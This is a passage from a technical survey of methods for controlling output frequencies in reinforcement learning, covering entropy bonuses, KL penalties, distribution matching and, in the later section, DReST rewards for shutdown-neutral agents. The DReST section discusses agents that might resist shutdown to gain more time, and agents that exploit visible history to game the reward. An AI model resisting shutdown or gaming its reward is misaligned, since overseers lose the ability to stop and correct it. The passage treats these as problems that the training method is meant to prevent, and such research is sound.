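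An entropy target is also ambiguous because it usually applies to the average over many situations. An average of half a bit could come from a policy that flips a fair coin on half its prompts and always makes the same choice on the others. Controlling the average action entropy also does not solve the path-counting problem.

### Entropy collapse in language-model training

Without a bonus or a similar control, reinforcement learning quickly uses up a language model's entropy. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on math and coding problems whose solutions a program could check. They measured token entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Over runs of 2,400 update steps, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came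 in the first 200 steps. By step 800, these figures were 94% and 93%.

Accuracy R and entropy H closely followed the curve R = −a · exp(H) + b, where a and b depend on the model and the data. The curve reaches its maximum accuracy, b − a, when entropy is zero. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold universally, since studies with other models and data have found different patterns.

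They trace the collapse to tokens that are already likely and also receive above-average rewards. Raising the probability of such a token sharpens the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely token flattens it. They express this as the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. A few tokens have much higher covariance than the rest. In one model's first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens.

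A plain entropy bonus was hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with other baselines.

Cui and colleagues then tried two methods that act only on high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of these tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven math benchmarks was 38.6% with plain GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov, and 40.6% with KL-Cov. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 45.8%, 50.3%, and 52.2%.

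Other remedies change either the advantages or the limits on each update. Clip-higher raises the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) explains that this preserves updates that increase entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026) proposes REPO, which modifies the advantages, and ADAPO, which adapts the update limits during training.

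*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the update limits and found that accuracy fell both when entropy collapsed and when it exploded. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends newer covariance controls over a global bonus, but warns that one of them, Clip-Cov, does not hold entropy at a target or prevent every collapse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a replication with a 7-billion-parameter model in which the accuracy of a Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps.

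### Whether token entropy preserves variety

Most of these methods aim to improve accuracy. High token entropy does not guarantee varied outcomes. Suppose a model asked for a random city always answers "Tokyo", but phrases the answer in eight equally likely ways. Its distribution over texts has 3 bits of entropy, but its distribution over cities has zero. This is another case of the path-counting problem, where the paths are the different wordings.

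In 2026, Lochab and colleagues tested a plain entropy bonus. They trained three models on about 10,000 competition math problems and measured what fraction of the mathematical expressions in each correct solution were absent from the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.182 with GRPO and 0.154 with the bonus, so the bonus made correct solutions more alike. The bonus lowered the score on three of the four benchmark groups. A version that added entropy to the advantage scored 0.181, almost the same as GRPO.

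The bonus did slightly improve pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. The gains over GRPO were 0.2, 0.6 and 2.1 percentage points for the three models. A model can solve a few more problems within 64 attempts even if its correct solutions to each problem have become more similar.

Two other comparisons offer little support for a plain entropy bonus. *DyJR* (2026) reports average accuracy on six math benchmarks of 29.7% with the bonus and 29.8% without it, although the test used only one configuration and did not measure variety. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) includes a small test in which the run with an entropy bonus solved 28.0% of problems within 32 attempts at its peak, matching the run with a novelty bonus. But it peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty-bonus run trained stably through step 20.

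A separate experiment in *DyJR* shows how much variety plain GRPO can remove. The experiment began by teaching a model five ways of working out a database query, each with a recognizable opening phrase. Before reinforcement learning, the model used all five approaches within 32 samples on about 80% of questions, but after GRPO it used only one on 95% of them.

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on two model sizes to see what kind of entropy remains after training. None of the methods was a plain entropy bonus, and they ran each only once. In every usable trained model, the effective number of correct solution strategies fell, to between 83.7% and 99.9% of the original model's. On the smaller model, KL-Cov ended with more token entropy than Clip-Cov but kept slightly less variety in correct strategies (94.8% against 96.0%). In all 12 models compared, token entropy was higher in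 wrong answers than in correct answers to the same questions. High average entropy may therefore reflect uncertainty in failed attempts.

Some image generators are an extreme case because they create a picture by repeatedly adding random noise on a fixed schedule, which also fixes the policy's entropy. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026), entropy stayed constant throughout training while the pictures converged on a single high-reward type.

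Petrenko and colleagues report better results with REPO and ADAPO. Models trained with these methods stayed diverse throughout training and could still learn well in new environments afterward. Controlling token entropy can therefore help, at least when the control is more selective than a plain bonus. But the goal in these language-model studies was variety in general, so they do not show that any of the methods can produce behaviors at specified frequencies.

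### Suitable targets

An entropy bonus suits exploration, where the agent only needs to keep trying alternatives and the exact frequencies don't matter. It also works for spreading choices roughly evenly over options with equal rewards, provided each option has about the same number of paths or wordings, as when a security agent names one of four servers in a single token. At α = 0.1, a server that accidentally earns 0.01 more reward than the others would have an optimal probability of 27% instead of 25%. The designer should still count the choices after training, since Sinha and colleagues' grid agent did not reach the distribution that its bonus favored.

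For uneven targets, the designer can build the proportions into the bonus instead of the rewards. Maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so for a 70/30 target, the designer can replace the uniform distribution with a reference policy that has a 70/30 split.

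## KL regularization toward a reference policy

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from a model that already writes well, and maximizing reward alone can damage that ability. To limit the damage, trainers often subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the KL divergence between the trained policy and a reference policy, multiplied by a positive number β that sets its strength. The reference policy is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

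### The optimal distribution

Let p be the policy's choice distribution, q the reference's, and r the reward. With natural logarithms, the objective is

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(p) = −β Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / (q(x) exp(r(x)/β))].

Let p\*(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective then equals β ln Z − β D(p‖p\*). Z does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is p\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference as a prior belief that the reward updates.

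Z cancels when we compare two outcomes:

p\*(x)/p\*(y) = q(x)/q(y) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

Suppose the reference robot goes left 90% of the time and both routes earn the same reward. The exponential is then 1, so the best policy also goes left 90% of the time. This is true for every β, so weakening the penalty doesn't make the robot take the rarer route more often.

To move the optimum to an even split, the designer has to reward right trips more, by enough to cancel odds of 9 to 1. The extra reward is β ln 9, or 2.20β, which is 0.11 at β = 0.05.

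If the reference policy splits evenly between the two routes but the left route earns 0.1 more reward, the odds of going left at β = 0.05 are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, which is an 88/12 split. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, the same reward gap makes the left route more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the right.

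In many language-model tasks, a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Suppose the reference robot takes the left road 45% of the time, the right road 5%, and the muddy footpath 50%, and gets a reward of 1 for either road and 0 for the footpath. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the footpath 0.005% of the time and splits the remaining trips 90/10 between the left and right roads. It nearly eliminates the bad option but keeps the reference's proportions among the good ones, so those proportions will be right only if the reference already had them right.

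The penalty also avoids the path-counting problem of entropy bonuses. Suppose the reference robot flips a fair coin to choose between the left and right bridges and, if it takes the right bridge, chooses evenly among twenty paths. If all the paths earn the same reward, the best policy also splits evenly between the bridges, because the twenty right-hand paths together have only half the reference's probability. Likewise, if the reward depends only on the answer, the number of ways to word an answer does not by itself affect how often the best policy gives it.

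### Full support and mode collapse

An exponential is never zero, so p\* gives a positive probability to every outcome that the reference can produce. This guarantee is one reason to expect a KL penalty to prevent mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) discusses KL and entropy terms as protection against collapse in a system where one model writes flawed reasoning steps and another learns to detect them.

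GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula to argue that the penalty often leads to collapse. The two positions are compatible. Full support only rules out probabilities of exactly zero, so it allows an outcome to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which will almost certainly never be sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability.

The guarantee weakens as β decreases. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each outcome keeps at least exp(−1/β) of its reference probability. That is 37% at β = 1 but only 0.0045% at β = 0.1.

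The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper overstates its mathematical result, since a balanced reference with equal rewards has a balanced optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, by Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), includes an example with 100 actions, where two separate blocks of 25 earn a reward. GRPO with a KL penalty covered both blocks at every positive β they tried. The method they criticize, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, collapsed onto one block at every β.

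Training can also collapse further than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with a random choice of 1 or 2, giving a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, across several values of β. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favored. The optimal policy would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum. A likely cause is the feedback described earlier, in which the more common outcome receives more of the training signal.

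Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the KL term only counteracts the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. They instead propose changing the reward itself through inverse probability scaling, which the section on group rewards covers.

### Choosing rewards to reach a target

A designer who knows the reference's outcome frequencies q can reach any target distribution t, as long as the reference can produce every outcome in t. The required reward is β ln(t(x)/q(x)), which cancels q and leaves t. For example, to turn a reference that goes left 90% of the time and right 10% into a policy that goes left 70% and right 30%, the reward for right trips must be 1.35β higher than for left trips.

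Errors in the estimate of q carry over to the result. If the reference actually goes right 5% of the time instead of 10%, the same rewards make the trained policy go right 17% of the time instead of 30%. Rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate. An outcome with a 1% chance appears about 10 times in 1,000 samples, so the estimate is typically off by about a third. A small β also magnifies errors in the reward. At β = 0.001, an accidental reward difference of 0.001 turns an even split into 73/27.

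GX-Chen and colleagues automate the correction for even targets with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, MARA picks the good answer with the highest reference probability as the anchor. It then sets each good answer's reward to the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of the anchor's reference probability divided by that answer's reference probability. For the 90/10 robot, this gives right trips the extra 2.20β. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many policies trained with MARA produced a nearly even split while still using the right format.

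The gains were smaller on creative prompts. Ten answers from Qwen3-1.7B contained an average of 4.0 distinct kinds of answer before training, 4.0 after GRPO, and 4.1 or 4.6 after MARA, depending on the version. MARA did not improve on GRPO in a separate measure of differences in meaning.

MARA uses the reference probability of each complete text, so its target is an even distribution over good texts. If an answer of "1" has more good wordings than an answer of "2", "1" becomes more common. A designer who wants an even split between the answers should use each answer's total reference probability, which usually has to be estimated by repeated sampling.

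### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty D(p‖q), where p is the trained policy and q is the reference, is the *reverse* KL. It is an average over the policy's samples, so the trainer samples from the policy and looks up the reference's probability for each sample. The *forward* KL, D(q‖p), is an average over the reference's samples. The trainer can collect these once, before training, and then needs only the policy's probability for each. If a target distribution replaces the reference, the forward KL requires samples from the target, which may be hard to obtain.

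Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". If we fit a single bell curve to a target with two distant peaks, minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this happens because one bell curve cannot match two peaks. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly can bring both divergences to zero.

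The two directions do lead to different optima when the objective combines them with a reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with a forward penalty, the best policy is

p(x) = β q(x)/(Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference can produce a highest-reward outcome.) With equal rewards, a 90/10 reference again stays 90/10. With an even reference, a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.05, the split is 81/19, compared with 88/12 for reverse KL.

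The difference grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.001, the worse route keeps a probability of 0.5% with forward KL and less than 10⁻⁴³ with reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that β, the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more than the direction of the KL. That is reasonable if the goal is to make all good answers common, since a policy that gives the worse route only 0.5% is still severely concentrated. But if the goal is for a rare outcome to appear occasionally, the direction matters a great deal.

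Forward KL also keeps probability on bad outcomes. Suppose half the reference policy's answers are wrong, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 while wrong ones earn 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy under forward KL is still wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.005% under reverse KL.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) limit this drawback by using forward KL only on questions that the model already answers well. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question. If at least six are correct (seven for stronger models), the model rehearses its own stored correct answers to that question during training. The remaining questions get ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. They also test a version that uses Jensen–Shannon divergence for the rehearsal.

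They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using questions from the Bird dataset. They tested it on Bird, on another query dataset, Spider, and on six sets of math problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. "One answer" means the answer the model builds by choosing the most likely token at each step, and "16 tries" means that at least one of 16 samples was correct. The math column averages results with 8 to 64 tries.

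| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, 16 tries | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward and reverse KL did about equally well on Bird, but forward KL did better on Spider and in math, where it prevented much or all of the loss of earlier abilities. However, the forward version trains on answers that a program has already checked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL's direction. The experiment also measured whether the model produced a correct answer within a number of tries, not how often it used each approach.

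### Matching a distribution within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes collapse to reverse KL. Training with an entropy bonus of weight α minimizes the reverse KL to a distribution proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward. As α goes to zero, this becomes ordinary policy training, and the target distribution puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers. The paper proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which approximately minimizes the forward KL to a more spread-out target.

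Forward KL would require samples from the target distribution, which are impractical to draw when there are too many possible answers to enumerate. DMPO instead samples a group of answers from the current policy and computes target shares proportional to exp(r/α) within the group. It then penalizes the squared differences between these shares and the policy's shares by adding a term to the GRPO loss. Squared differences keep the training signal bounded, whereas forward KL's signal can grow without bound when the policy gives an answer almost no probability.

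The paper tests DMPO on hard optimization puzzles, such as finding short tours through many cities. On a quality score based on near-optimal solutions, DMPO reached 43.9% on text puzzles, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on puzzles with images, compared with 38.4%. Scores on mathematical reasoning rose by 2.0%.

They do not show that the model samples answers in the target proportions, and the method's design makes that unlikely. DMPO computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token to avoid penalizing long answers. Suppose two answers of 100 tokens each have target shares of 60% and 40%. DMPO's penalty is zero when the typical token in the first answer is 1.5 times as likely as in the second, which makes the whole first answer 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, times as likely as the second. The paper states that a perfect match makes the policy sample in proportion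 to exp(r/α), but in general this is true only for answers of one token. The penalty also does not directly adjust the probability of answers missing from the group.

### Strategy collapse

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies collapse at the level of solution strategies. It groups answers into one strategy if training on one answer makes the others more likely and all of them respond similarly to other updates. On math problems, these groups roughly matched methods a person would recognize as different.

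One paper proves that, under its assumptions, GRPO and two related algorithms are very likely to concentrate on a single strategy for each problem. A second theorem states that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to keep its accuracy. Together, the theorems predict that accuracy will eventually drop sharply. In experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy on a 2026 math competition collapsed for all the baselines, including GRPO with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty.

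A third theorem explains how such penalties can fail. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by a large enough multiple of β, the optimal policy uses the best strategy almost exclusively. For KL, the formula for p\* gives the required multiple. If the best strategy has a 10% share in the reference policy, it gets at least 99% in the optimal policy once its reward exceeds the second-best's by 6.8β, which is 0.34 at β = 0.05.

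The theorem assumes that each strategy is a single choice with one reward. Collapse is less likely if the policy can adjust individual answers. Suppose a model uses algebra and geometry equally often, and algebra succeeds 90% of the time and geometry 80%. Under the theorem's assumption, with β = 0.05, the 0.1 gap in reward produces an 88/12 split in favor of algebra. If training can instead favor the successful attempts within each strategy, the ratio is 90 to 80, or about 53/47. Huang and colleagues define strategies as answers that move together in training, so the first calculation fits their model better. How far real training separates good attempts from bad ones is an empirical question.

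They also propose a warning signal based on the gradients of the sampled answers' log-probabilities, which show how the model's outputs would have to change to make each answer more likely. The signal is the squared length of the sum of these gradients divided by the sum of their squared lengths. With eight answers, it is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and 8 if they are identical. They set the alarm threshold at 1.013 from measurements on models before reinforcement learning, and the signal crossed it before accuracy fell.

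Mesh Learning prompts the model with several solution methods for each problem and discourages any one of them from improving much faster than the others. It raised benchmark scores by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. Under certain conditions, every strategy provably keeps a nonzero probability. Like full support, this is a weaker guarantee than a specified frequency for each strategy.

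### Preference matching

Some methods build a particular distribution into the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers, and a reward model learns a score r for each answer that predicts their choices. In the usual model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is exp(r(A))/(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, the reward gap r(coffee) − r(tea) is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

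Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, also want the trained model to recommend coffee 70% of the time. An ordinary KL penalty does this only if β = 1 and the reference policy recommends coffee half the time. With β = 1 and a reference that recommends coffee 90% of the time, the best policy recommends it 95% of the time. With an even reference and β = 0.1, the best policy recommends it 99.98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call it *preference collapse* when the minority's preference practically disappears. They show that replacing KL with other divergences from the same broad family does not remove the reference's influence.

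*Preference matching* replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the 70/30 split. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, this is provably the only such addition to the reward that works for every set of preferences. The trainer doesn't need to know the percentages in advance, but the reward model's scores must reflect them accurately, including in scale.

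The method had the problem described in the section on entropy bonuses when it was applied directly to language models: the huge number of bad texts outweighed the good ones. OPT-1.3B, a small open model, produced unnatural text with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to texts that are likely enough under the reference policy, and use a KL penalty for the rest.

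A test of this version compared the model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers with the reward model's predicted preferences. The average KL divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method reduced the bias, but neither model came close to matching the preferences. For comparison, if people were evenly divided between two answers and a model always gave the same one, the divergence would be 0.69 nats.

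### GFlowNets and FlowRL

Generative flow networks are trained to produce each result with probability proportional to its reward. For a 70/30 target between two single-token answers, the designer sets the rewards to 7 and 3, without needing an exponential or a reference policy. A common method trains the policy together with an estimate of Z, the sum of the rewards of all possible results. It penalizes the squared difference between ln Z + ln p(x) and ln R(x), where p(x) is the policy's probability of producing x and R(x) is the reward for x. When this difference is zero for every x, p(x) equals R(x)/Z.

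The designer needs to know the ratios between the target probabilities but doesn't have to calculate their sum. A language model treats each complete text as a separate result, so an answer with more wordings gets more probability unless the designer divides the reward among them. For example, the designer can multiply each text's reward by the probability the reference policy gives that text, given the answer, so that the rewards for each answer add up to 7 or 3.

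FlowRL applies this idea to language-model reasoning. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, it learns Z for a target proportional to exp(r/α), where the designer sets the rewards and α. Its optimum is therefore as sensitive to reward errors as that of an entropy bonus. The paper objects that FlowRL still minimizes reverse KL and so can lose some of the good answers. This can happen during training if the policy stops sampling an answer before learning its correct probability. The optimum still includes all the good answers, because the reverse KL is zero only when the policy matches the whole target.

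### Distributional control

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, let the designer state frequencies directly. For example, a designer may want half of all generated biographies to be about women. The method looks for the distribution that meets this requirement while staying as close as possible to the original model q, as measured by D(p‖q). With one requirement, the solution is

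p(x) ∝ q(x) exp(λ φ(x)),

where φ(x) is 1 if the text has the desired feature and 0 otherwise. The number λ takes the place of a reward divided by β. If only 10% of the original model's biographies are about women, λ has to be ln 9, or 2.20, the same correction that the 90/10 robot needed. Several requirements lead to several terms, each with its own λ.

A program finds λ by sampling texts from the original model, checking which have the feature, and adjusting λ until the weighted samples have the desired frequency. A second stage trains a policy toward p by minimizing the forward KL. Since the program can't sample from p directly, it samples from another policy and gives more weight to texts that are more likely under p than under that policy.

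This method is the closest match to the designer's problem, because its target is a stated frequency and its optimum keeps the original model's variety within each outcome. The number of ways to word each outcome does not distort the result. The designer needs to know the desired frequency and be able to recognize the feature reliably, and the original model has to produce the feature often enough to estimate λ. A single λ controls only the overall frequency across prompts, so a target that must hold on every prompt needs a separate λ for each. With a reward that responds to the policy's recent choices, the designer can avoid estimating the original model's frequencies.

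## Rewards that depend on choices in earlier episodes

Thornley and colleagues train shutdown-neutral agents with a reward called DReST. During training, DReST corrects how often the agent chooses each episode length by giving a smaller reward for lengths the agent has chosen too often.

### The purpose of DReST

More time usually lets an agent achieve more of its goal, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. This is dangerous if the goal is harmful. Thornley and colleagues want a safeguard that works even then. Their agent would care how much it achieves in a run of a given length, but not how long the run lasts.

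They treat random choice as the sign of having no preference, so the agent should choose at random among the available run lengths, then always take the best run of that length. It should not always choose the shorter run, because an agent that prefers early shutdown might misbehave to cause it.

One worry is that such an agent would also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that an agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Resisting shutdown only changes the probabilities of different lengths, and it uses up time or other resources. An agent that is willing to leave the choice between two lengths to chance has no reason to use resources to change their probabilities. They prove that such an agent never resists shutdown, given several further assumptions, such as that resisting always uses up some resources. The section on new situations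 covers tests of this prediction.

The split does not have to be exactly even for this purpose. An agent that takes the longer run 60% of the time still lacks a preference by their definition. The designer of a survey simulator or a security patrol needs to control the split more precisely.

### How the reward works

A *mini-episode* is one run of the task. A *meta-episode* is a series of such runs, all from the same starting situation. In the experiments, agents collect coins, and a coin earns a reward of

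λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m),

where

- i is the position of the current run in the series, starting from 1;
- a is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one;
- k is the number of different lengths available;
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9;
- c is the value of the coin;
- m is the largest total value that the agent could collect in a run of this length.

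If the agent had chosen all k lengths equally often so far, it would have chosen each one (i − 1)/k times. The exponent is the number of times it has actually chosen this length minus that even share. Suppose there are two lengths and the first four runs were long, long, long and short. The even share is two, so the fifth run's multiplier is 0.9^(3 − 2) = 0.9 if the run is long and 0.9^(1 − 2) ≈ 1.11 if it is short.

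Subtracting the even share also stops the rewards from shrinking as the series goes on. Without the subtraction, the multiplier would fall to about 0.04 after 63 evenly divided runs.

Dividing by m means that a perfect short run and a perfect long run both earn 1 before the multiplier, even if the long run offers far more coins. A trained agent should therefore take a long run with two coins over a long run with one coin, but choose at random between either of these and a short run with one coin. This differs from ordinary indifference, because someone who is indifferent between a one-coin short run and a one-coin long run would always take the long run once it offered a second coin. No single utility score for each run can represent the agent's preferences.

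### The best policy over two runs

Suppose there are two runs and two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects every coin it can. Its reward is 1 in the first run. In the second, its reward is 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 if it chooses the same length again and 0.9^(−0.5) = 1.054 if it chooses the other length.

| Policy | First run | Second run, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same length | 1 | 0.949 | 1.949 |
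| Fair coin | 1 | 1.001 | 2.001 |
| Alternating | 1 | 1.054 | 2.054 |

An agent that cannot tell the two runs apart cannot alternate. All it can do is choose the long run with some probability p each time, which gives an expected total of

1.949 + 0.211 · p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = ½. An ordinary reward gives a straight line in p, as the first section showed, but here the second run's reward depends on two choices, so the formula contains p² and the curve has a single peak.

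### The theorem on optimal policies

According to a theorem by Thornley and colleagues, a policy that maximizes expected total reward over any series of more than one run collects as much as possible at each length and chooses all lengths with equal probability.

The first half holds because the multiplier is always positive and depends only on the lengths, so collecting more coins in a run always raises the total. For the second half, they argue that a length earns less the more often the agent has already chosen it. Shifting probability from a common length to a rare one should therefore raise the total until all lengths are equally likely.

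The second half is true for two runs but false for some long series. Evening out an early choice can lower the expected reward of later runs, which one step of the proof wrongly rules out. Suppose the first two runs have the same length. Choosing the third run's length with a fair coin then earns ½(0.9 + 1.111) = 1.006 on average, compared with exactly 1 after one run of each length. The average is higher because the reward for the neglected length rises by more than the reward for the overused length falls.

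The effect builds up over a long series. If the agent chooses a length with probability p, the average multiplier for that length in run i is ((1 − 0.1p)/√0.9)^(i−1). Adding up all the runs gives the following totals for two lengths and λ = 0.9:

| Policy | 32 runs | 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 32.7 | 66.9 |
| One length 32% of the time | 31.0 | 67.6 |

The fair coin is better over 32 runs, but the uneven policy is better over 64.

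This matters less in practice if the training algorithm credits each run only with its own reward. The less common length then gets a higher average reward, so training makes it more common until both lengths get the same average reward, which happens at the even split. An algorithm that also credits early runs for the rewards of later ones could settle on an uneven split. The designer can prevent this by keeping the series short or λ close to 1.

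However, both precautions make the reward less robust to other errors. Over two runs with λ = 0.9, the multiplier can offset an advantage of only about 11%. If perfect long runs earn 12% more than perfect short ones before the multiplier, the best policy is to always take the long run.

### Why the agent must not see its earlier choices

An agent that can see its previous choice can alternate, which earns more reward over two episodes than choosing by coin flip.

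Other patterns earn more reward in longer series. Over 64 runs, alternating earns 65.7, slightly less than the fair coin. But 32 short runs followed by 32 long ones earn about 102, because the multiplier for long runs keeps growing while the agent avoids them. An agent could follow this plan without any record of its choices if it knew the number of the current run. The designer therefore has to hide both the run number and the history of choices from the agent.

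This is easy in a gridworld, a small maze on a grid, where the agent sees only its own position, which coins are left and whether a button is still there. It is also easy for a language model that answers each prompt in a new conversation. It is harder for agents with persistent memory, such as assistants that keep notes between tasks. Even without notes, an agent might work out its place in the sequence of episodes from a clock, a file that an earlier run changed, or a shrinking budget.

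One solution is to save the agent's memory and surroundings before the series and restore them before every run. The agent can then remember older tasks and the current run, but nothing from the other runs in the series. This works in a simulation or on a virtual computer, but not if the runs have lasting effects elsewhere, such as emails sent to real people.

A deployed agent may be able to see its past choices again. It no longer receives the DReST reward, so it gains nothing by alternating. But training never included a visible record of past choices, so the designer can't assume that the agent will keep choosing at random. Language models can behave quite differently when they see their earlier answers, as GPT-4o did when it wrote a list instead of answering in separate calls.

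### Experiments with one gridworld at a time

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST in nine gridworlds, with separate simple agents for each. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

They used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that follows. Their version was tabular, so the agent stored separate probabilities for each situation instead of using a neural network. They avoided algorithms that estimate the value of each action and pick the best one, because the standard versions cannot learn to choose at random. Each agent trained on 2,048 series of 64 runs, with λ = 0.9.

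Thornley and colleagues define *usefulness* as the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose. They report that ten agents trained with an ordinary reward had an average length entropy of 0.199 bits, equivalent to a 97/3 split, and a usefulness of 0.936. Ten DReST agents had a length entropy of 0.9945 bits, equivalent to about 54/46, and a usefulness of 0.900.

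The 64-run calculation above uses the same settings, and its best policy has an entropy of only 0.90 bits. The agents chose more evenly than that. Perhaps the updates credited each run mainly with its own reward, or the 1% difference in total reward was too small to affect training.

DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents. Although each series consists of 64 runs in the same maze, the agent learns about both coins and lengths from every run.

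### Unequal rewards

DReST requires m, the most that an agent could achieve at each length, which may be unknown in a realistic task. Thornley and colleagues therefore tested DReST without dividing by m. In a gridworld with one coin worth 1 and another worth x, they tried values of x from 0.01 to 100, with ten agents for each. Length entropy stayed above 0.5 bits for every x from 0.1 to 10.

An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to an 89/11 split, so the agents still chose at random but not necessarily evenly. The average multiplier formula gives a similar split of about 84/16 (0.62 bits) for a tenfold difference in value over 64 runs with λ = 0.9, if each run gets credit only for its own reward. The more valuable length becomes more common until its lower multiplier cancels its higher value.

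Thornley and colleagues conclude that a rough estimate of m is enough, perhaps from samples of what the agent achieves. If the differences are larger, the designer can strengthen the correction by lowering λ. This works well for shutdown neutrality, where an 84/16 split may be acceptable. A designer who needs 50/50 has to know m more accurately, although small errors do little harm. By the same calculation, if one length earns 10% too much, the agent ends up choosing it about 51% of the time.

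The multiplier works as intended only when rewards are positive. If a run ends with a negative reward, a multiplier below 1 makes the penalty smaller, so the agent does better by repeating the overused length. A designer whose task includes penalties has to shift the rewards above zero first. A run that earns zero reward gives no information about which length to choose, so the agent has to earn some reward at each length before DReST can balance them.

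### Neural networks in unfamiliar gridworlds

A table of probabilities doesn't help an agent in a gridworld it has never seen, so Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained the agents on 976 gridworlds, used another 96 to choose the training settings, and tested the agents on 200 new ones. They used PPO and A2C, two common algorithms in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward. Each series had 32 runs, and training lasted 100 million steps.

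DReST is simple to combine with these algorithms, because the trainer only has to multiply the usual reward by the DReST factor. But the critic becomes harder to train, because the reward for the same action changes as the agent's behavior changes.

The table gives averages over five training runs for each method, all on the 200 test gridworlds.

| Algorithm | Reward | Length entropy (bits) | Usefulness |
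|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
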